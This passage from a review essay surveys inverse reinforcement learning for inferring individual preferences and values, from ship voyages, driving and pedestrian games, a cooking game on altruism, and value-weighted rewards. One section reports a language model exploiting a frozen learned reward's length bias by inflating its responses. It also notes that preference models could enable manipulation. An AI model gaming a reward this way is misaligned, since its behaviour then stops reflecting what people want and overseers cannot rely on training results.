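Failing to find hidden preferences is informative only if the method can detect them when they exist. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues checked this with artificial ships, giving some a hidden preference for sailing farther north and others for sailing farther south. At the strongest setting, the preference explained 32% of the variation in behaviour, about as much as vessel identity did in the real data.

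PEMIRL still predicted worse than the shared model at every setting. But inferring the preference could have helped only a little, because a preference for north or south changes a ship's decision in only a few places. Even a model given each ship's true preference had a likelihood only 3% better than one without it.

The second test gave the artificial ships habits of moving in certain compass directions. A model that knew each ship's habit had a likelihood 14% better than a shared model's, so there was more for a latent context to find. PEMIRL's likelihood was 11% worse than the shared model's. A classifier that tried to identify a ship's habit from its context was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Giving PEMIRL's information term ten times as much weight closed about half of the gap with the shared model.

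These tests were small, with one training run and ten test ships each, but they weaken the main result considerably. PEMIRL's failure to improve predictions for real ships doesn't show that the ships had no hidden preferences, because it also failed on artificial ships that did have them. Adding the context lowered the likelihood by about 9% when the artificial ships had no hidden preference, and by about 10% when they had the strongest preference for north or south. A model with a context could in principle match the shared model by ignoring the context, so these losses come from training or from poor estimates for new ships. The 16.5% loss in the real data probably has a similar cause.

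The comparison within routes, which doesn't depend on PEMIRL, is the better evidence that a context isn't needed to model these ships. Its scope is narrow, though, because the models' actions included only direction and not speed, the main difference between vessels. The context might have helped a model that also chose speeds, although the speed differences were also smaller within routes.

### Prediction, realistic routes and reward transfer

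Besides comparing next-move predictions, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used each reward to plan whole voyages. They also trained a new policy on each frozen reward to see how often the policy reached its destination.

| Reward | Probability of the actual move | Length of planned route, compared with the real one | New policy reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | 17% | 0.77 times | 18% |
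| Nonlinear, shared | 22% | 12 to 14 times | 59% |
| Nonlinear, with a context | 20% | 12 to 14 times | 59% |

The probabilities differ slightly from those in the first table because here every decision counts equally. The linear reward gave the worst predictions but by far the most realistic routes, though these stayed in the right corridor and did not reach the destination. The nonlinear rewards predicted single moves better but produced routes that were far too long. Small errors in the reward can have little effect on any one move but send a ship in circles over hundreds of moves.

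In the transfer test, a new policy trained on the linear reward at first reached its destination in up to 39% of voyages, but the rate fell to 18% after it learned to loiter in high-reward areas. The nonlinear rewards worked much better, with or without a context.

Reaching a port is weak evidence about a ship's individual preferences. Every ship is heading for a port, so any reward that favours getting closer to the destination could do well. A better test of the context would be whether the new policy's behaviour varies from ship to ship in the same ways as the real ships' behaviour.

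How a method was implemented mattered more than whether it had a context. The reward that transferred best came from a version of AIRL that had no context and followed the original formula. New policies trained on that reward reached 81% of destinations. The original PEMIRL code had the best likelihood of all the IRL models, giving the actual move a probability of 28%, but new policies trained on its reward reached only 35% of destinations on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three training runs. In one run, they did no better than random moves.

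The original code's good predictions don't show that its context was useful. It was trained partly by directly imitating the demonstrations, and it scored almost the same as behavioural cloning, which has no context. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also report that the variance of the code's encoder output collapsed during training.

Models that used earlier moves in the same voyage predicted even better, though none of them infers a reward. The best gave the actual move a probability of 44%, so a ship's recent course was much more informative than a summary of its other voyages.

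### From ships to drivers

A vessel is a poor stand-in for a person because its captain and crew change, and the owner or customer may decide where it goes and how fast. A single context for each vessel would average over all these people. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues suggest that grouping voyages by company, cargo or season may be more useful.

The results are more encouraging for car drivers, who are closer to the case that interests us. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) reports that a reward model learned style vectors from individual drivers' trajectories, and that these vectors closely matched the real differences within and between drivers. But these differences may not all be preferences, since a driver may also keep a longer distance because of worn brakes. As in the Arctic, the right comparison would be a reward shared by all drivers that takes the road and traffic conditions as input.

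### How far ahead do people plan?

A person who plans only a few steps ahead can seem indifferent to distant rewards, so an inferred reward may partly reflect foresight. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tried to measure reward and foresight separately in two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed busy roads within a 30-second limit. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car.

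The researchers fitted a separate model to each pedestrian, typically using 112 crossings, far more than the three voyages available for each test ship. Fitting one model took up to 75 hours. The study therefore tests whether measures of individuals are trustworthy even with plenty of data, not whether a shared model can infer a new person's preferences from a few demonstrations.

Each person's model has one reward and four policies. The policies learn from the same reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, called planning depths and written h. In the pedestrian game the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Beyond that point, each policy relies on a learned estimate of what will follow. A further network, the router, looks at the current state s and decides how much weight each policy should get:

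π(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) × πₕ(a | s)

In the first stage of training, a version of AIRL learns the reward and the four policies, with the policies weighted equally. In the second, the router learns the weights that best predict the person's actions, while everything else stays fixed. If someone near a car acts more like the two-step policy, the router gives that policy more weight there.

The table shows how often each model's most likely action was the one the person took, in episodes kept out of training.

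| Model | Pedestrian game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 55% | 63% |
| Four depths, weights fixed during each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Four depths, weights varying with the state | 65% | 72% |
| Behavioural cloning | 69% | 79% |

The second row is a matched control like the one in the Arctic study, because it uses the same reward and policies as the third row. In the pedestrian game, about two-thirds of the improvement over standard AIRL came from having several policies, and about one-third came from letting the depth vary with the state. On the highway, the two changes contributed about equally.

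These scores are still modest. Highway drivers did nothing in 79% of the recorded steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have scored higher than all the IRL models.

Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards that the new method and standard AIRL inferred for each person. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 on the highway. Between two training runs of the new method, the correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.80 and 0.87. So in these games, changing the assumption about foresight altered the inferred reward only slightly more than repeating the training did. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of the person's behaviour in one environment, not as their true preferences. The games also awarded points, so people were partly pursuing the designers' goals.

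### Links with questionnaires

Researchers can check what a model infers about people against their answers to questionnaires. Kim and colleagues tested whether anxious people varied their planning depth less, and whether impulsive people, meaning those who tend to act without thinking, changed their depth differently when a vehicle was near.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for game score |
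|---|---|---|
| Variation in depth and anxiety, pedestrian game | −0.30 (p = 0.033) | −0.23 (p = 0.108) |
| Change in depth near vehicles and impulsivity, pedestrian game | −0.18 (p = 0.214) | −0.25 (p = 0.080) |
| Change in depth near vehicles and impulsivity, highway game | 0.29 (p = 0.048) | 0.42 (p = 0.003) |

The two results for impulsivity have opposite signs. Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that people on average planned less far ahead near vehicles in the pedestrian game and farther ahead on the highway, and that impulsive people changed more in both settings. This explanation is plausible, but only the highway result is statistically significant. The highway measure was also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.20 between training runs.

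The link with anxiety depends on how long the router trained. The version that predicted new episodes best showed almost no link, with a correlation of −0.08. The reported version, trained for 500 steps, predicted slightly worse and showed a correlation of −0.30. After 10,000 steps, predictions were much worse and the correlation was −0.34. The researchers chose 500 steps partly because it gave consistent measures across training runs, and they did not use the questionnaires to choose. But the result is still weak evidence about how anxious people plan, because the link is missing from the most predictive version.

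### Can the method recover a known answer?

Psychologists' standard check for a measure of this kind is parameter recovery. They simulate people whose true values they know, fit the model to the simulated behaviour, and compare the estimates with the true values. The test with artificial ships in the Arctic study was of the same kind.

How accurately hidden preferences can be recovered depends on the amount of data per person as well as the method. In the previous section's example of walkers who differ in their dislike of hills, the correlation between true and estimated dislike would be 0.65 with three walks each and 0.89 with sixteen. These figures are a best case, because the example assumes that the model of behaviour is exactly right.

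Kim and colleagues used each person's fitted model to simulate as many episodes as that person had played, then fitted a new router to these simulated episodes. In the pedestrian game, the original and recovered values for the change in depth near vehicles had a correlation of 0.90. On the highway, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.84. For the variation in depth, the measure linked to anxiety, the correlation was only 0.59.

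They then simulated people whose mix of depths never changed with the situation, so the true variation was zero. The method still gave a typical variation of 0.25, compared with 0.43 in the original models. The estimates for these simulated people also correlated with the real people's anxiety scores, at −0.24. The link in the real data could therefore come from differences in people's usual planning depths rather than from how much they adapt to the situation.

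The check covered only the router. The four policies stayed fixed and had also generated the simulated behaviour, so the check doesn't show that the method can recover a person's reward, or distinguish a change in foresight from a change in how carefully someone acts near a car.

Poor recovery is common even in simpler models:

- In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), researchers compared models of what people value. The one that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, had seven parameters per person. When they simulated people from it, the overall correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.63, and some parameters came back much better than others.
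- *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) tested estimates of how quickly people learn. For true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mostly on how noisy the simulated choices were.
- In *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026), researchers searched for short formulas to approximate a standard model of quick decisions. When they selected formulas only for fit, 12 of 968 could recover all four of the model's parameters.

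The second example has the same problem as walker C, whose weak preference for flat routes might have been carelessness. The third shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate parameters, so a researcher who wants them may have to select for them directly.

### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

A model can also predict choices well while misrepresenting what drives them. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) showed this with simulated participants, whose true decision rules are known. In the main task, each participant chose among four options 200 times while the average payoff of each option drifted. Participants learned from their payoffs and also tended to repeat or avoid their last choice. Xie varied the relative strength of learning and this tendency.

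Xie trained several models to predict the next choice from past choices and payoffs. To test whether a model used the payoffs as the participants did, Xie replaced each participant's payoff history with somebody else's and left the choices unchanged. Both the model and the true decision rule were then used to compute new probabilities for the same choices.

The difference was largest when the participants cared only about payoffs. A fine-tuned language model gave their actual choices an average probability of 68%, close to the 70% given by the true rule. After the swap, the true rule's average probability fell to 9%, but the language model's fell only to 56%. The language model had learned to predict choices largely from earlier choices, which resulted from earlier payoffs. Someone who looked only at the model might conclude that the participants hardly cared about payoffs.

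A simple learning model predicted worse, with an average probability of 57%, but its response to the swap was closer to the true rule's. This trade-off did not appear in a second task, where participants searched a grid for high payoffs and the language model did better than the simple one on both measures.

This experiment concerns responses to changed payoffs, not estimates for individuals, which Xie tested separately by fitting the correct type of decision rule to each participant's first 150 choices. For 85% to 97% of participants, several sets of parameters fitted exactly equally well. These ties arise partly because the simulated rule depends only on which option ranks highest, not on the size of its lead. When payoffs had little influence on the choices, near-best fits could also give payoffs very different weights.

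Even when the parameters were uncertain, the fitted rules in the main task often responded to the swapped payoffs much as the true ones did, because the alternatives that fitted equally well also behaved similarly. This is a reason to test what an inferred reward predicts when conditions change, as well as whether its parameters are correct. Xie's participants were all simulated, so the results show that these errors can happen, but not how often they occur with real people.

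## What can it contribute to teaching AI human values?

An AI system that acts for people needs to know what they value, but few people could write that down. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of a value depends on the situation, and that surveys of people's values take too much human work to be used widely. Behaviour is easier to collect. Someone who can't say how much time they would give up to help a stranger may show it when a stranger asks for help.

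Learning a separate reward for each person also avoids training an AI on an average person. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises today's language models as "one-size-fits-all" because their training data come from all over the internet. It proposes that an AI learn a community's values as a child does, by watching the people in it. Latent-context IRL could go further and learn each member's values.

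Researchers have so far tested only parts of this idea. The studies below learn rewards for groups of people, for audiences or for simulated individuals. None uses a context encoder to infer a real person's values from a few demonstrations.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latinos would be more altruistic on average. Each participant played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks have 60 seconds to make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant's kitchen had onions close to the stove, but the other cook had a long walk to fetch them. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soups. Participants weren't told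 that the other cook was a computer program.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference may not be purely cultural, because women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers found that gender and political leaning were also related to sharing.

The researchers then used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network to learn one reward function for each group. The data were 2,958 short trajectories from the first round, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. About 16% ended with the participant sharing the onion. The network scored each state using 18 numbers describing things like the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion.

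Oliveira and colleagues measured altruism by dividing the average reward along a sharing trajectory by the average reward along a cooking one. This ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward than for the White group's. Without retraining, it stayed higher in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder.

A further test used a different task. At each step, a simulated agent decided whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers treated onions as an example of a resource and carried over two numbers from the learned rewards:

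| Agent | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Never shared onions | 0 | 1 |
| Learned from White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Learned from Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Always shared onions | 1 | 1 |

The agent trained on the Latino group's reward donated more often. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the researchers matched onions to money by hand, and we would expect an agent to donate more if it gets more reward when the other agent has money. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the two groups would have differed in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this next.

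The study learned one reward per group, not per person, and the group averages reveal little about individuals. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in altruistic behaviour. The published test statistic implies that group membership alone explained about 4%. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since a single round is short, but an assistant that assumed every Latino user had the Latino group's reward would be stereotyping.

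The same data could support a more personal model. Participants supplied an average of about ten trajectories each, so a context encoder could infer each person's reward from some of their trajectories and test it on the rest.

### Separating self-interest from concern for others

Sharing an onion doesn't show why someone shared it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the same behaviour can come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate others. Their model splits a person's reward into what they want for themselves and how much they care about the people they are with:

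total reward = own reward + λ × average of the others' own rewards

Here λ is the person's level of altruism, whereas earlier it stood for choice noise. At 0, the person ignores everyone else. At 1, they care about the others' average reward as much as their own. A negative value means they want the others to do badly.

Watching someone with only one companion isn't enough to separate their own preferences from their concern for the companion. Suppose walker A chooses the route on a walk with walker B, who likes hills as much as A dislikes them. A takes the flat route 75% of the time, which implies that its total reward is 1.1 higher. This could be because A mildly dislikes hills and doesn't care about B, or because A strongly dislikes hills but cares about B's enjoyment.

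A second companion can settle the question. If A takes the flat route 96% of the time with someone who dislikes hills by 2.2, the total difference on those walks is 3.3. B's own difference is −2.2, so we have two equations:

- with B: own difference − 2.2λ = 1.1
- with the other companion: own difference + 2.2λ = 3.3

The solution is an own difference of 2.2 and a λ of 0.5. Person A dislikes hills and also cares about other people, though less than about themselves.

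In this example, we already knew what the companions wanted, but Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can also infer everyone's rewards and altruism together. For groups of n members, n + 1 people can be enough if each person appears in two groups that behave differently enough. The observer then recovers the altruism levels exactly and the rewards up to a constant. The proof uses a rank test like the one Rolland and colleagues developed for different environments, because a new companion changes the consequences of a person's actions much as a new environment does.

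Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism levels was 0.02 when the demonstrations came from several groups and 0.35 when the same number came from one group.

They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs who were slightly hostile to one another and worked two at a time. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted, then trained an AI partner to help that chef, with a level of altruism the researchers could set. The partner behaved almost exactly as if it had known the chef's true reward, although it had learned only from hostile chefs. With another IRL method, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the method hadn't separated the chef's own wishes from the chef's hostility.

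The model assumes that people know what their companions want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Most people care more about a friend than a stranger, so the model would need at least a separate λ for each kind of relationship. Researchers using latent-context IRL should collect support demonstrations of a person with several different companions. In Oliveira and colleagues' game, the other cook always needed the same kind of help, so the data don't show whether people helped out of concern for that cook or, say, out of a habit of answering requests.

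### Named values with personal weights

Another way to make a reward more informative is to build it from values with names. Holgado-Sánchez and several groups of colleagues have developed this approach in three papers. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means in a given setting but differ in how much it matters to them. Person j's reward is a weighted sum:

Rⱼ(s, a) = Σᵥ wⱼᵥ × Rᵥ(s, a)

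Rᵥ scores how well an action serves value v and is the same for everyone. The weight wⱼᵥ is how much person j cares about that value. The researchers call the shared scores a "grounding" and a person's weights a "value system".

In one of their examples, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability and chooses between two routes:

| | City centre | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
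| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total, with weights of 2 and 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 |

The city route is better for the value the driver cares about most, but the driver takes the motorway because it saves so much fuel. The weights also depend on the units the researchers use to measure each value.

The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learns what a value means from pairs of trajectories, each with a rating of how much better one trajectory serves that value. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to each person's behaviour to infer how much weight they give each value. In a simulation of firefighters who balanced good professional practice against saving lives at any cost, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The method had access to each simulated agent's full policy in this test, so it didn't have to infer the weights from a small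 number of demonstrations.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied a related method to an existing Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two journeys. The researchers assumed that time, cost and comfort guided these choices, and defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains. A single set of weights on these three factors for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, and three sets matched 84.5%.

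| Group | Travellers | Largest weight | Choices matched | Travelling on business | Going shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The method assigned each traveller to whichever group best fitted their choices, which would improve the match a little even if the groups weren't real. The purposes of the trips are better evidence that the groups are real, because the method didn't use them. But they also suggest the weights partly reflect circumstances. A business traveller may choose a fast, expensive train because an employer is paying, and a cheap one at the weekend.

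*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the grouping method to tasks with many steps. In tests with simulated firefighters, rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5% of new comparisons, yet policies trained on those rewards were useless because the comparisons had not covered the situations the policies got into. When the method also collected the simulated firefighters' preferences about trajectories its policies were producing, the learned rewards predicted 96.8% of new comparisons and the policies were close to the best possible. A reward can therefore match most of people's stated preferences and still be unsafe to act on.

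### Are named weights easier to interpret than a latent vector?

The coordinates of a latent context have no fixed meaning, a problem that named values solve. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also multiply personal weights by shared features, but their "comfort" feature has to agree with labelled examples of comfort, so two people's comfort weights refer to the same thing.

The weights can still be wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's true weights for these values were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights produced practically the same routes, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. Someone reading them would wrongly conclude that this driver cares about the environment. Labelling the first weight "sustainability" makes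 the error more convincing, since nobody would draw that conclusion from an unlabelled number.

A named value can also include preferences unrelated to its name. When the train study used one set of weights for all travellers, comfort received a weight of 0.99. The researchers suspect this was because their definition of comfort didn't determine which journey was more comfortable in 28% of the comparisons, for example when one journey had fewer changes but less frequent trains. The model could score those journeys in whatever way best predicted people's choices, so its "comfort" score may have included some of the travellers' preferences about time and cost.

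Choosing the values in advance has the same drawback as Tanskanen and colleagues' reward formula, since the model can only represent other preferences in terms of the listed values. A latent context could represent a walker's interest in dogs even if nobody had thought to include it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs more data for each new person than methods that represent a user with a learned vector.

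A model could give each person a weight for every named value and a short latent context for anything the names leave out. Training would have to penalise the latent context, as Chen, Paleja and colleagues penalised personal styles, so that it didn't capture what the named values could explain. If the latent context still improved predictions for new people, that would suggest a value was missing from the list.

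### Learning a reward for a language model

Most methods for training language models on people's preferences use comparisons between responses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead learn a reward from example responses. They treat a prompt and its response as one trajectory and describe it with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length. They then train a simple classifier to tell the example responses from the model's own, and use the logarithm of its output as the reward.

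The researchers used this method to train one language model to answer adults and children differently. Each audience had its own classifier, so the same feature could count for more with children than with adults. The model was told which audience it was answering, so it didn't have to infer a latent context.

No humans took part in the experiment, despite the paper's title. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the 4,000 example responses, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the results. The children's reward therefore represents GPT-5.1's idea of a good answer for a child, which may differ from what children or their parents want.

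The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's responses to those of the original model, a small one with three billion parameters. Fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce the examples, which is behavioural cloning for language models.

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
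| Fine-tuning, then maximising the learned reward | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The learned reward improved the model for both audiences, even though it came from the same examples as the fine-tuning. Simply maximising the two scores made the model worse, probably because a good response also depends on how its features fit together. But with a different model, Gemma 3, maximising the scores worked better than the learned reward, with a win rate of 75.9% against 61.8%.

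The reward also failed when the researchers froze it. The classifier rated longer responses as more like the examples, so the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, while the examples averaged 532. The win rate was only 58.1%. Because the reward used a few named features, the researchers could trace the problem to the weight on length. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest responses kept them near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features also worked, with a win rate of about 84% whether or not the reward was frozen.

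This matters for teaching values because a main reason for learning a reward is to reuse it. A reward that works only while someone keeps correcting it is useful for training, but it isn't a reliable record of what people want. Unlike AIRL's classifier, Wiliński and colleagues' classifier also leaves out the policy's probabilities, so its signal fades as the model gets better at imitating the examples.

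A latent-context version could replace the audience label with a vector inferred from a few responses the user had written or edited. It would need examples from many real users, and a test of whether each user preferred responses chosen with their own vector to those chosen with someone else's.

### Does a single reward leave out too much?

A reward function reduces everything a person cares about to one number for each step. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that an AI should treat values as separate objectives, so it can recognise each one and adjust when their importance changes. Their rewards keep some of this separation, so an assistant using them could explain that a route is fast but wasteful, which it couldn't do with only a total.

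To make a choice, however, their model still adds the values together, so enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. Suppose a driver would never speed past a school. A model might fit this driver's behaviour by giving speeding there a penalty of 50 and each minute saved a reward of 1. It would predict every ordinary trip correctly, but it would also predict that the driver would speed past a school to save an hour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model values in terms of good and bad outcomes rather than duties, and they suggest studying alternatives to fixed weights and simple addition. For now, a designer could add the driver's rule as a separate limit on what the assistant may do, but the driver or the designer would have to supply it.

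The meaning of an action can also depend on how people understand the situation. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researchers presented it as a local tradition of gift-giving, even though the payoffs were the same. A reward function can represent this only if the state includes how the researchers presented the game.

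### Behaviour is not endorsement

People often do things they wish they didn't. A smoker trying to quit still buys cigarettes, and IRL will infer that they value smoking. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, behaviour alone can't show which actions are mistakes.

The cooking game gives a milder example. Between the first and last rounds, participants played in the kitchen with the long walk. Those who received help there shared about twice as many onions in the last round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. Models trained on the first and last rounds would therefore infer different levels of altruism for the people who were helped, even though the rounds were only minutes apart, and neither round shows which level those people would endorse.

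Some behaviour also harms others. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an AI could learn a community's prejudices along with its altruism, and they propose filtering the data it learns from and the actions it takes. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method is more precise because it can keep what a hostile chef wants for themselves and discard the hostility. But in both cases someone has to decide what to discard, because the data show that the chefs were hostile but not whether an assistant should ignore their hostility.

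An inferred reward is best treated as a guess that the person can correct. If the reward has named weights, an assistant could tell a traveller that they seem to care more about comfort than cost and ask whether that is right. If the latent context has no labels, the assistant could show the person which choices it would make for them in a few new situations. People can then reject a preference that they act on but don't endorse. This won't work if they give the answer that sounds best, so their answers, like their behaviour, are only evidence of what they value.

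Letting people see the inferred reward would also help protect them from manipulation. Oliveira and colleagues worry that someone could use an AI to imitate a person's culture and win their trust, and an accurate model of that person's preferences would be even more useful for manipulating them.

### Weighing people against each other

Even if an AI knew each person's reward function perfectly, it would still need a rule for deciding what to do when people disagree. Suppose three people have to walk home together, and the flat route is worth 1 more than the steep route to each of the first two people but 3 less to the third. A majority vote would pick the flat route. Maximising the total reward would pick the steep one, because 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Minimising the largest loss to any one person would also pick the steep route, since nobody loses more than 1 by taking it, while the third person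 loses 3 on the flat route.

The sum also depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which their behaviour doesn't determine. If the third person's choices are only half as noisy as the model assumed, their true figure is −1.5, and the sum now favours the flat route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make each person's weights add up to one. This puts the weights on a common scale, but it doesn't show that two people with the same weights care equally strongly about the outcome.

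This objection applies to using IRL as a complete theory of what an AI should do, which few researchers propose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish estimating people's value systems from combining them, and IRL can help only with the estimates. How to combine the value systems is a question for ethics and politics, which people could settle by voting or negotiation.

Fitting one reward to everybody also weights people, by how much data they supply, so someone who records a hundred walks counts ten times as much as someone who records ten. With separate rewards, the designers have to choose the weights openly, and other people can object to them.

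Many decisions don't require weighing one person's interests against another's. For example, a railway's booking app could recommend a fast train to one of the Swiss travellers and a cheap one to another. The railway has to weigh their interests only when it decides something they share, such as the timetable.
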